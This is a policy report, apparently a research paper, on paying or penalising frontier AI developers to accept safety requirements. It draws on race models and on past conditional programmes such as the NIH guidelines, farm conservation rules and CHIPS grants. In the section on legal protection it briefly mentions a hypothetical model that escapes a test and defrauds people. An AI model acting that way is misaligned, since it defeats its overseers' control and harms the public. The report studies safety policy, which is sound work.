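CNAS points out that how much a company gains from safety depends partly on how it earns its money. A developer that sells to hospitals might therefore need a smaller payment to accept safety requirements than one that sells entertainment.

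### Two companies that wait for each other

Suppose a safety requirement would cost each of two competing developers $200 million and bring each $300 million of private benefit. A developer that complies alone also loses $2 billion of business to the other. These figures are invented. The table shows how one developer fares, compared with neither complying.

| | The rival complies | The rival stays out |
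|---|---|---|
| This developer complies | gains $100 million | loses $1.9 billion |
| This developer stays out | gains $2 billion | no change |

This developer is $1.9 billion better off staying out, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which neither complies, although each would gain $100 million if both did.

To persuade both developers with payments alone, the government has to offer each of them $1.9 billion, or $3.8 billion in all. A $1.9 billion penalty for staying out would work just as well, and neither developer would pay it because both would comply. Combining a $200 million payment with a $1.7 billion penalty for each developer would also work, and would cost taxpayers $400 million in total.

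The penalty works only if developers expect it to be enforced. If the government caught only half of all violations, it would have to set the penalty at $3.8 billion to get the same effect. A developer that expects to talk officials out of collecting the money will ignore a penalty of any size.

In principle the government could do without either by drawing up an agreement that takes effect only once both developers have signed. A developer that signs then gains $100 million if the other signs and loses nothing if the other doesn't, so each should sign without being paid. But someone has to check that both comply, and the agreement has to include every rival that could take the $2 billion. If a third developer in another country stayed out, the original problem would return.

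The same reasoning explains why a company might ask for regulation of its own industry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Bueno de Mesquita points out in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such firms may support common rules because the rules ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. The model also implies that a firm that can credibly commit to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too. The table above assumes that the rival takes the business. If rivals would slow down instead, the company would lose less business and need a smaller payment.

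### How the sums compare with the companies' own

For a frontier developer, *g* is probably much larger than *c*. In November 2025, the essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-6, then a future model, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, and that safety testing might add 0.1 percent. People who worked at AI companies suggested 1 percent, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. That would be $250 million to $750 million, so the hypothetical $200 million is slightly low.

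Delay could cost far more. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If a safety requirement had delayed the products responsible for that growth by one quarter, OpenAI might have lost revenue equal to as much as the full increase, about $3.3 billion. Revenue is not profit, and some of the growth would have come anyway, but a loss on the order of $2 billion is realistic.

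The payment of $1.9 billion equals about 17 days of OpenAI's revenue in that quarter. It is a little over a tenth of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported in its filing to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), so the payment would cover about two weeks of its cash burn.

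Reports of OpenAI's operating loss in a single quarter range from $10.9 billion, in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, to $13.5 billion, in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. A company losing money this fast would welcome public support. It would still refuse the requirement if it expected compliance to cost more than the government offered, especially since its investors are paying for growth. For the government, $3.8 billion would be more than a third of the $10 billion research programme that RAND examined, and it would pay for two companies to accept one requirement.

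An experiment with human players also suggests that people care a great deal about falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

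Players were no more careful when the limit was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. They were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and more likely to choose it when they were behind. The researchers had planned to test only the effects of risk and found the effects of rivalry afterwards, so another experiment is needed to confirm the effects of rivalry. People playing for small sums are also a weak guide to how a company's board would behave. If boards behave similarly, a promise that rivals will face the same rules may persuade them more than further evidence of danger.

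### Which kind of payment buys the most safety?

A government can attach different conditions to its money. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* (Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu) compares three schemes with a computing subsidy that developers may use as they like. An *earmarked subsidy* makes only safety research cheaper. A *certification-based subsidy* covers all of a developer's spending, but only if an auditor finds that the developer's spending plan will reach a set level of safety. The third scheme uses the same audit but fines developers that fail it.

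Earmarked subsidies, certification-based subsidies and penalties generally do more for safety than the plain computing subsidy. Certification-based subsidies and penalties can also do significantly better than earmarked subsidies on both safety and cost. This comparison extends the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), in which competing developers divide their resources between safety and performance. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, unrestricted money always speeds up development, but it can also make the outcome safer if there are few competitors.

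A simple example shows why a threshold can be cheaper than an earmarked subsidy. Suppose a developer would spend $100 million on safety without help, and the government wants it to spend $300 million. The value to the developer of each further dollar spent falls steadily, from a full dollar at $100 million to 50 cents at $300 million. The numbers are again invented, and the example leaves out rivals.

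| Scheme | How it gets the developer to $300 million | Public cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked subsidy | Pays half of all safety spending | $150 million |
| Certification-based subsidy | Pays a lump sum for reaching $300 million | just over $50 million |
| Penalty | Fines the developer if it spends less | none, apart from audits |

The earmarked subsidy has to cover half of every dollar the developer spends, because the developer stops spending once the next dollar is worth less to it than its own share of that dollar. The subsidy therefore also covers half of the $100 million the developer would have spent anyway. The lump sum only has to make up the developer's loss on the extra $200 million, which is $50 million because that spending is worth $150 million to the developer.

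The lump sum depends much more on good information than an earmarked subsidy does. If officials offered $40 million in this example, the developer would refuse and stay at $100 million, whereas an earmarked subsidy that was slightly too small would still buy most of the increase. A certification-based subsidy also needs an auditor who can judge whether a plan will make a system safe enough, which is harder than checking that the developer spent the money.

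Jensen and colleagues stress that the auditor should judge how safe a developer will be after receiving the subsidy. If a government instead chose developers already known for caution, they might become less careful once they had the money. Competitors denied the subsidy might also take more risks in response.

The developers might want the penalty, even a severe one. In the two-company example, a penalty of $1.9 billion leaves each developer $100 million better off than no policy, because it stops the other from defecting. They would prefer the payments, which leave each $2 billion better off.

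### Rewards are safer when nobody knows the danger

Penalties seem best when the government knows that the behaviour is harmful, because punishing harmless behaviour is itself harmful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* makes the related point that fines raise safety spending without public money but reduce the profits from AI, and so may slow its adoption.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) simulate this problem as a race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. In every round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but a winner that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on how likely a disaster is for a developer that always skips them.

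| Chance of disaster | What developers do without incentives | What is best for them as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78 percent | Take precautions | Precautions |
| 33 to 78 percent | Mostly skip precautions | Precautions |
| Below 33 percent | Skip precautions | Speed |

Incentives are needed only in the middle row. The model has no government, so careful developers apply the incentives themselves. They slow down careless rivals or speed up careful ones, for example by withholding or sharing knowledge, and both methods also slow the developers who use them. Punishment usually worked at least as well as reward in this row, and it could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. A reward helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. By the paper's formula, if a reward adds three units of speed to the recipient and takes one and a half from the giver,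 rewarding developers win out once the chance of disaster exceeds 44 percent, instead of 78 percent.

In the bottom row, effective punishment made developers too cautious, while rewards did no harm. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when a technology's danger is unknown, but that punishment may be stronger when the danger is known to be high.

For public policy, the model's main weakness is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If it also hurt outsiders, precautions would be worth taking at much lower probabilities of disaster, and punishment would go too far in fewer cases. A later simulation, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), provides stronger support for rewards. In it, an institution with a limited budget tries to get people to keep a commitment. Rewards work better than penalties at every budget, and fierce competition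 increases their advantage. But the simulation counts the cost of penalties against that budget, whereas a fine that everyone avoids by complying costs only its enforcement.

### When companies slow down without being paid

A government would waste its money if the companies were going to be careful anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of other American AI companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow development without government intervention.

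In the model, each company chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant speed *v*, expressed as a fraction of the companies' full speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The parameter *h* measures how much danger the companies would face if they raced.

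If *h* is below (1 − *v*)(α − β), the companies race. If *h* is above (1 − *v*)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, and they can settle on advancing only as fast as safety does. Between these two values, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. The next table uses α = 2 and β = 1, as in some of the paper's examples, and an invented constant danger of 0.3.

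| Speed of safety research, *v* | The companies race if *h* is below | Constant racing is unstable if *h* is above | Outcome when *h* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Restraint |

Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, but their result suggests what would happen if public grants to universities increased it. Companies would give up less growth by waiting for safety research, so restraint would become more attractive. Governments could therefore win developers' cooperation without paying them. But if the danger grows steadily with the distance from safety, racing may remain a possible outcome even when safety research is very fast. A company that is already far ahead of safety also keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

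In the middle row of the table, the companies need money less than they need a reason to trust each other. A government might give them one by organising a simultaneous slowdown, after which neither company would gain by breaking away. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company that can hide its best model for months can build a larger lead before the other finds out. If the delay is too long, restraint may collapse. Requiring companies to tell an inspector about unreleased models would therefore let the government pay less for other requirements.

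### Paying developers to report dangers

A government might also pay developers to report dangerous abilities they find in their own models. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows how this could backfire. A public warning lets other people prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced models, so a rival may infer from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

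A developer with a valuable lead has the most to lose from this, so it stays silent more often. A reward persuades some of these developers to report. A warning then becomes stronger evidence of a lead, so the rival speeds up more often, which keeps some of the developers silent despite the reward. Over a wide range of rewards, a larger reward therefore brings more warnings and makes each one more likely to accelerate the race. Ding's numerical example gives these results, with the reward in the model's own units and the change in risk measured against a world without warnings.

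| Reward | Dangerous findings reported | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in the probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 percent | 11 percent | −0.020 percentage points |
| 1.725 | 13 percent | 38 percent | −0.039 percentage points |
| 3.25 | 21 percent | 61 percent | −0.024 percentage points |
| 6.25 | 38 percent | 100 percent | +0.077 percentage points |

The risk is lowest at a reward of 1.725. Above 4.2, it is higher than if nobody could issue warnings at all. Officials might not notice, because the mix of advanced and less advanced developers among those reporting stays the same over most of this range. They would see more warnings of the same quality and could easily call the scheme a success.

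With no reward, warnings always lower the risk in this model. The developer itself bears the downside of a warning, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A reward can lead it to warn even when the danger is greater. A limited reward still helps if the developer has so little to lose from an accident that it would otherwise warn too rarely. If the developer has a great deal to lose, any reward makes an accident more likely.

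Confidential reporting works much better than public warnings. Ding adds a confidential channel that offers the same reward but reaches fewer defenders and is hidden from the rival. At a reward of 3.25, adding this channel cuts the chance that a public warning speeds up the rival from 61 to 8 percent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

The percentages follow from the values Ding chose, and the model covers one rival's response to one discovery. No clear real-world example exists yet. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving defenders access to such tools. Ding notes that we can't tell from the public record whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

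### Inducements other than cash

Governments can also offer other things that developers want. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies with a strong safety record priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. Some of these would reduce the developer's loss rather than add to the payment. If the hypothetical $2 billion loss came from a 100-day delay, each day would cost $20 million, and a procedure that took 30 fewer days would save the developer $600 million. The necessary payment would fall from $1.9 billion to $1.3 billion. Hiring more inspectors might achieve this far more cheaply than a grant, as long as their checks remained as thorough.

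The government loses little by preferring a safer product in its contracts if that product is as good and as cheap as the alternative. Otherwise it must accept a higher price or a worse product. OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework includes a "procurement gate", which would presumably make some contracts depend on meeting safety requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that gate, like the proposal's outside audits, relies on prerequisites that the proposal does not spell out. Someone would have to decide what auditors should measure before a contract could depend on passing an audit.

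Legal protection may be worth more to a developer than contracts or faster clearances. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers could not be sued when customers misuse their models. The essay *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that the protection would not cover a loss of control, such as a model that escaped from a test and began defrauding people. The protection needs no public spending, but victims of misuse would lose their claim against the developer. The public would therefore be safer only if certification prevented more harm than the fear of lawsuits does.

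Recognition is the cheapest inducement. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that they publish some of their safety methods. The model is the Baldrige Award for quality in American business, which carries no cash prize. Its benefits were about 820 times its costs, according to an analysis for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Arbel also cites an American workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages and are allowed to fly a special flag. But careful employers are the most likely to join, so the flag may not have caused the difference. A medal might persuade a developer that was already close to accepting the requirements, because it could help with recruiting researchers, but it would not make up for $2 billion of lost business.

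A government could also make developers compete for a reward. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator set a minimum level of safety and bar any model below it. The regulator would then pair the remaining models at random and give a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval, to the developer of the safer model in each pair. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers also spend money on safety and cannot get it back.

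Suppose meeting the minimum safety standard costs $100 million and the premium is worth $60 million. A developer that expects its opponent to meet only the minimum can win the premium by spending slightly more. Its opponent can work this out too, so both have a reason to go beyond the minimum. In calculations by Bornstein and colleagues, the auction raised safety levels by about 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with a minimum standard alone.

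The auction cannot replace a mandate, because it relies on the regulator's power to keep unsafe models off the market. It also assumes that one score can express how safe a model is. TRAILS's *Harnessing Market Forces*, an account from the researchers' own institute, says that a regulator and ways of measuring safety would have to be created first. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so they might also learn to stop just above the minimum and take turns winning the premium.

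### Should companies be paid for this at all?

Arbel's main argument for rewards is political. In April 2026, Arbel described a federal government that sees AI as a race with China and wants fewer rules, and an industry that fights even mild ones. Under those conditions, even a perfect mandate may never pass, and then it would protect nobody. Senators can support tax credits and contract preferences without arguing for restrictions on American companies, and Arbel thinks the case for these rewards grows stronger as the race intensifies.

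Arbel also argues that rewards would prepare the way for later mandates. Nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for AI, and companies paid to work on safety would help find out what works. Once most of them followed a practice, courts could treat it as the standard of reasonable care and hold the others to it. Volvo fitted three-point seat belts as standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. This example shows that a voluntary practice can come before a law, but Volvo acted without a subsidy, so it does not show that payment produces such a practice.

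The oldest objection is that nobody should be paid for not endangering others. The public does not usually pay factories to stop poisoning a river. In the two-company example, payments and penalties lead to the same safety, but payments give the developers $3.8 billion for a change that would have benefited both of them anyway. Critics already think the industry gets too much public support. In the AI Now Institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here*, co-director Amba Kak describes the American government as almost committing to underwrite the market "no matter what".

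This objection is strongest for requirements that make a developer control its own risks, such as testing a model before release. It is much weaker for work with large benefits to others, such as publishing a safety method that rivals can copy, because few people would call that a duty. A government could therefore require the tests by law and pay developers to publish their methods.

The other serious objection is that payment encourages companies to hold out for more. Only the developer really knows its own *b*, *c* and *g*. If it claims that complying would cost it $3 billion of business instead of $2 billion, the price of its consent rises from $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion, and officials would find the claim hard to disprove. Companies may also delay steps they would otherwise take unpaid. The two developers in the example should sign a mutual agreement because each gains $100 million,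 but not if they expect an offer of $1.9 billion next year. Each new requirement would then start another negotiation. Arbel underestimates this problem in saying that rewards "foreclose nothing", because a company that has been paid for one test has a reason to refuse the next without payment.

A credible threat of regulation would weaken the company's bargaining position, because each dollar of penalty reduces the payment needed by a dollar. But Arbel recommends rewards for cases where the government cannot pass a mandate. The threat is weakest in those cases, so the government would have to pay more.

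Governments can discourage companies from delaying by announcing a fixed payment in advance and lowering it each year. They can also reclaim the payment from companies that don't meet the requirements, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel would add tax surcharges on unsafe developers. *Both eyes open* (2023) applies the idea of reclaiming money to private regulators that the government pays to supervise AI companies. The government could pay these regulators in advance and take the money back if they miss an unsafe company, whereas a bounty for each unsafe company they caught would pay them nothing when every company behaved well. A developer that has already budgeted for its subsidy would have a similar reason to meet the safety requirements, provided the government was willing to reclaim the money.

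## What have governments obtained by attaching conditions to money in other industries?

The United States has attached conditions to public money for universities, farmers and chipmakers, and has offered factories recognition instead of money. Recipients usually accepted the terms, but officials had more trouble checking whether they complied and rarely withdrew support from those that did not.

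### Laboratory rules that came with research grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called for a voluntary pause in certain high-risk experiments. In 1976 the NIH, the American medical research agency, issued safety guidelines for the work.

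Despite their name, the NIH Guidelines are mandatory for every institution that takes NIH money for such research, according to University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). The university's training slides list the guidelines as a term and condition of the funding and warn that breaking them can lead to suspension or termination.

The condition extends well beyond the research the NIH pays for, and a single grant can bring all of a university's recombinant DNA research under the rules. NIH (2002) told scientists in a notice that even a privately funded experiment must follow the rules if the organisation hosting or sponsoring it has any NIH support for this kind of work. Nova Southeastern University explains in its guidance that biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution observes it.

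The institution does most of the checking itself. The head of each laboratory must register covered experiments with the institution's biosafety committee. A few kinds of experiment, such as some that would make microbes resistant to drugs, need approval from both the committee and the NIH before they begin. An inspector can confirm these steps from records without judging whether an organism is harmless.

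The original guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Many private organisations in the United States and abroad followed them anyway, according to an NIH notice, and the official text in the Federal Register (1994) has a separate part on voluntary compliance. This is some evidence that safety rules written for public research can spread to industry, but a company with no grant to lose could stop complying at any time. Companies may also have complied to prevent the legislation that Congress was considering in the late 1970s.

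How much the money achieved is hard to tell, because scientists had proposed the pause themselves and many would probably have taken precautions without a grant at stake. Nearly all the large research universities also took NIH money, so there is no similar group outside the rules to compare them with. The condition did put competing laboratories under the same rules, so a careful laboratory had less reason to fear losing ground to a careless one.

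### Farm payments that depend on soil and wetlands

The Food Security Act of 1985 attached conditions to larger sums. Farmers who take federal payments must use approved methods to limit erosion on land that erodes easily, and they must not drain wetlands to plant crops. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Agricultural Conservation* (2003) that the benefits came to more than $20 billion a year and that the soil rules covered 104 million acres, or 28 percent of the country's cropland. In 2014, Congress added crop insurance subsidies to the benefits a farmer could lose for breaking the rules (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

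A farmer who wants none of these benefits can ignore the conditions. GAO's *Farm Programs* (1990) found that the law therefore left substantial areas of fragile land unprotected.

Erosion on land subject to the rules fell by about 35 percent between 1982 and 1997. *Environmental Compliance in U.S. Agricultural Policy* (Claassen, Breneman and colleagues, 2004) also found a decline. Farmers converted 235,000 acres of wetland a year to agriculture before 1985, but only 27,000 a year from 1992 to 1997.

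But the erosion figures start three years before the law, and over the same period new equipment and techniques gave farmers commercial reasons to conserve soil. GAO concluded that the effect of the conditions was hard to quantify. About 27 percent of the land under the rules was still losing an average of 24 tons of soil per acre each year, compared with 5 tons for cropland as a whole.

Enforcement was weak. The Agriculture Department's conservation service inspected a sample of farmland each year and reported that 98 percent complied. GAO doubted this figure because about a fifth of the sample was land where violations were unlikely, such as permanent rangeland. Almost half of the service's field offices were carrying out at least one part of the rules improperly, and 36 percent did not always check for wetland violations. In 14 of the 20 offices that GAO visited, staff did not always inspect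 when the soil was most exposed, such as at spring planting.

Farmers could appeal a violation to a local committee, whose members were generally farmers elected by other farmers in the county. From 1993 to 2001, these committees waived 4,948 of 8,118 violations, or 61 percent, and restored $40.4 million of the $59.6 million at stake. The government withheld about $19 million over those nine years, roughly one cent for every $100 of benefits. Because inspections were poor and waivers frequent, it is hard to attribute this small total entirely to farmers complying for fear of losing benefits.

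Enforcement was still weak when GAO reviewed the wetland rules again in *Farm Programs* (2021). The conservation service checked about 1 percent of farm tracts a year. It found fewer than five violators a year among the roughly 417,000 tracts in North and South Dakota, the states with the most wetland. Committees granted 243 of the 301 requests for leniency that farmers made between 2010 and 2018, and some of those farmers had broken the rules before.

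The service agreed to direct its checks towards riskier land, and did so in 2024. It has not told its staff to report every possible violation they notice, because it doubts that it has the legal authority and fears damaging its relations with farmers.

### Chip subsidies and their changing terms

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is a closer comparison for AI because most of its money went to a few very large companies in an industry the government considers vital to national security. Congress provided $39 billion, mainly for building chip factories in the United States. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.9 billion in grants to 19 companies, including Intel, Micron, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025).

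The grants covered a median of 14.2 percent of a project's capital cost, and the companies had to find most of the rest. Micron's $6.4 billion grant is less than 3 percent of the $250 billion it now plans to spend in the United States (James, 2026, *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*).

In return, recipients accepted limits on their business abroad. For ten years, with few exceptions, they may not build a new chip factory in China or another "country of concern". They may not expand an existing factory's capacity there by more than 5 percent, or 10 percent if it makes older types of chip. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, officials measure capacity in units such as silicon wafers per year, and a company that breaks the limit may have to repay its whole award. Recipients also took on duties in the United States, such as training workers and, in some cases, providing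 childcare.

Twenty-seven of the 40 projects had profit-sharing clauses, meant mainly to discourage applicants from understating their expected profits. A company that forecasts low profits appears to need a larger grant, but if it must hand over part of any profit above a threshold, a forecast that is too low may cost it money later. Half of the thresholds were above $7.7 billion, and officials did not generally expect to collect anything.

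A similar clause might discourage an AI developer from exaggerating the cost of a safety requirement, but auditors would have to establish the true cost afterwards. That would be harder than checking a factory's profits, which appear in its accounts, because a developer's accounts don't show which customers it lost to a faster rival.

Commerce normally pays only after a company proves that it has completed a milestone, such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that 11 companies had completed 24 milestones by April 2026, all by the contractual deadline.

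It is less certain that the grants caused the construction. TSMC received $2.9 billion for its first Arizona factory, which Commerce certified as complete in June 2025, but it had started building before Congress passed the law. The effect of the limits on China is also hard to isolate. Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* explains that the limits partly overlap with American export controls. A company that stays out of China may therefore be obeying either set of rules.

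The biggest change to the terms came in August 2025, when the Commerce Department released Intel from most of its obligations and paid it $5.7 billion early in exchange for a 9.9 percent stake in the company. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American stock market regulator, sets out the new terms.

| Condition of Intel's original award | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before payment | Removed |
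| Share cash flow above set thresholds | Removed |
| Follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires | Removed |
| Limit expansion of chipmaking in certain foreign countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Spend none of the money on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |

Under the new terms, a project counted as complete once Intel had spent an amount equal to the award, whether or not the factory was producing chips. All six of Intel's projects therefore counted as complete the day the terms changed, including one in Ohio with a $1.5 billion award. Most of the remaining duties were ones Congress had written into the law, which officials could not bargain away as easily.

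The government's shares were worth $8.9 billion at the time of the bargain and $44.6 billion by July 2026, a large profit on paper. But owning part of a company gives a government a financial reason not to penalise it, since a large penalty would also reduce the value of the government's shares.

Intel may not have needed the money. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said it didn't in a video released by the Commerce Department, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *Intel Warns U.S. Stake Could Hurt International Sales* (2025), a repost of a news summary. His remark is weak evidence because he had just accepted the government as a large shareholder and had a strong reason to reassure other shareholders.

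Commerce also amended the awards of 13 other companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Many of the changes were ordinary adjustments to large building projects. One company moved a project to a different piece of land. Another got two more years for two projects and added a third that it could finish sooner. Other amendments removed requirements to provide childcare.

The Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for chip research, though not because recipients had broken their conditions. Most of the cancelled money was for Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a national research centre. The Justice Department had decided that Natcast's creation was unlawful, reversing its earlier advice. Natcast laid off all its staff, and $64.1 million had already been spent on expenses such as leases. Commerce ended another award, for a research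 institute, because it did not fit the new administration's priorities.

### A flag and fewer inspections

Arbel recommends the Voluntary Protection Programs, a workplace-safety scheme, as a model for AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, has run them since 1982 for employers with unusually good safety systems. Members get a flag, public praise and freedom from routine inspections. OSHA also features them in press releases and officials' speeches, as Barab (2012) told Congress on the agency's behalf. It still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints at their sites.

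To join OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, a workplace needs a safety system that has operated for at least a year, no wilful violations in the past three years and an injury rate below its industry's average in at least one of those years. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), three to five people usually spend about four days inspecting an applicant. Membership more than doubled in the five years to 2008, reaching 2,174 workplaces, but that was only about one in every 4,000 US workplaces.

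The entry rule alone could explain the injury rates that Arbel cites, which are about 50 percent below industry averages. In an invented example, half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, so the average is four. If OSHA admits only workplaces from the safer half, the programme's members will have half the average rate before the programme has changed anything.

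The 50 percent figure is also OSHA's goal for members, according to Senator Murray's office, but some fall far short of it. GAO found that 12 percent of the sites had injury rates above their industry's average. One site's rate was four times the average.

A later audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), found similar problems. Of the 1,834 members it examined, 157 had above-average injury rates. Another 79 had stayed in the programme after inspectors cited them for serious, wilful or repeated violations. OSHA's policy allowed a member with a high injury rate to remain for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates are only one sign of how well a workplace protects its staff, and that the vast majority of members had exemplary safety systems.

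The injury rates were unreliable. The auditors compared the rates in 63 of OSHA's site evaluations with the employers' own annual reports, and in 38 cases the two differed by more than half. The auditors did not choose the 63 at random, so the error rate for the whole programme may be different. OSHA used these rates both to judge the programme's members and to advertise its success.

After GAO recommended an evaluation in 2004, OSHA hired consultants to study whether membership makes workplaces safer, but a flawed design and a low response rate made their study unreliable. When GAO reported in 2009, OSHA had no plans for another. A better study could compare members with applicants that narrowly failed to qualify.

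GAO also reviewed the 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The programme's files did not record how its staff had responded to the deaths, although one site had seven serious violations related to a death. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information* (2017), an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, still found problems with information about deaths. The audit followed a complaint about OSHA's response to the death of a contract worker.

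### When a condition holds

Four cases are too few to prove why some conditions hold and others do not, but they differ in ways that matter for AI.

| Programme | How much recipients needed the support | What officials could check | What happened when recipients fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering guidelines | Universities relied on it; many companies took none | Registrations and approvals | The NIH can suspend or end funding |
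| Farm payments | More than $20 billion a year at stake | Eroding soil and drained wetlands, at the right season | Local committees waived most penalties |
| CHIPS Act grants | A median of 14 percent of capital cost | Finished factories and their output | Few had fallen short; Commerce removed Intel's milestones |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | No cash, only recognition and fewer inspections | Safety systems and injury records | Members could stay for up to six years |

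Frontier AI developers most resemble the large chipmakers, since both can raise private capital. The chip grants suggest that rich companies will accept conditions in return for a modest share of their costs, but that share would still be expensive in AI. A government that covered 14.2 percent of the cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026 would pay $6.4 billion, as much as Micron's whole award.

The chipmakers' conditions were also fairly easy to meet. They had to build factories, which many wanted to do anyway, and stay out of markets that export controls had already partly closed. A safety requirement that delayed an AI developer's products could cost the developer much more, so the government would have to pay a larger share or accept a milder condition.

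The NIH got broad coverage for little money by applying its condition to everything a funded institution did in the field. The same approach could work for AI research at universities, where a laboratory that needs free computing would probably agree to safety rules for all its models. A frontier developer would compare the value of that computing with the cost of applying the rules to every product it sells, and would probably buy its own computing instead. The government would do better to offer developers something they cannot buy, such as access to classified information about threats, on the same condition.

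Safety is harder to observe than a factory or a drained wetland. The genetic engineering guidelines avoid this difficulty by requiring particular precautions, and a government could do the same in AI. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran a test, reported an incident or gave outsiders access to a model, so the government could enforce these conditions without first defining safety. Meeting them would not prove that a model is safe, because a developer may run every required test and still miss a dangerous ability.

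The government should also collect the evidence itself where it can. OSHA relied on injury figures from the employers it was rewarding, and many of those figures were wrong. An AI developer would have the same reason to choose a test that makes its model look safe, and outside critics would find that harder to detect than a missing injury report. Inspections also need to happen early enough. Conservation staff who missed the spring planting could not see the worst erosion, and an inspector who first sees a model after its release cannot prevent the harm it does in its first weeks.

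Threats to withdraw support are likely to be least effective against frontier developers. The American government wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it had a similar interest in Intel. Officials who believe the country needs a company will hesitate to demand money back from it, even when it has plainly broken a promise. The few specialists who can judge a developer's safety may also have worked there or hope to, which would put them in a similar position to the farmers who ruled on their neighbours' appeals.

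After the cancellations in chip research, a developer also has reason to doubt that the next administration would honour a payment promised for five years' time, so it would value that promise at less than the full amount.

Paying soon after each completed step eases both problems. The developer does not have to rely on a distant promise, and officials only have to withhold the next payment instead of recovering an old one. Recipients must cover their costs until each payment arrives, which frontier developers can afford but which rules out many universities and start-ups unless someone lends them the money.

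## What have AI companies agreed to so far, and did public money matter?

Frontier developers have let governments test unreleased models, promised to hire outside auditors and offered public researchers computing power worth hundreds of millions of dollars. As far as is publicly known, no government paid them to do any of this. These cases therefore show what companies will do without payment, but not what payment would achieve. In another case, a government used its spending to loosen a developer's limits.

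### Britain's package and the companies' gifts

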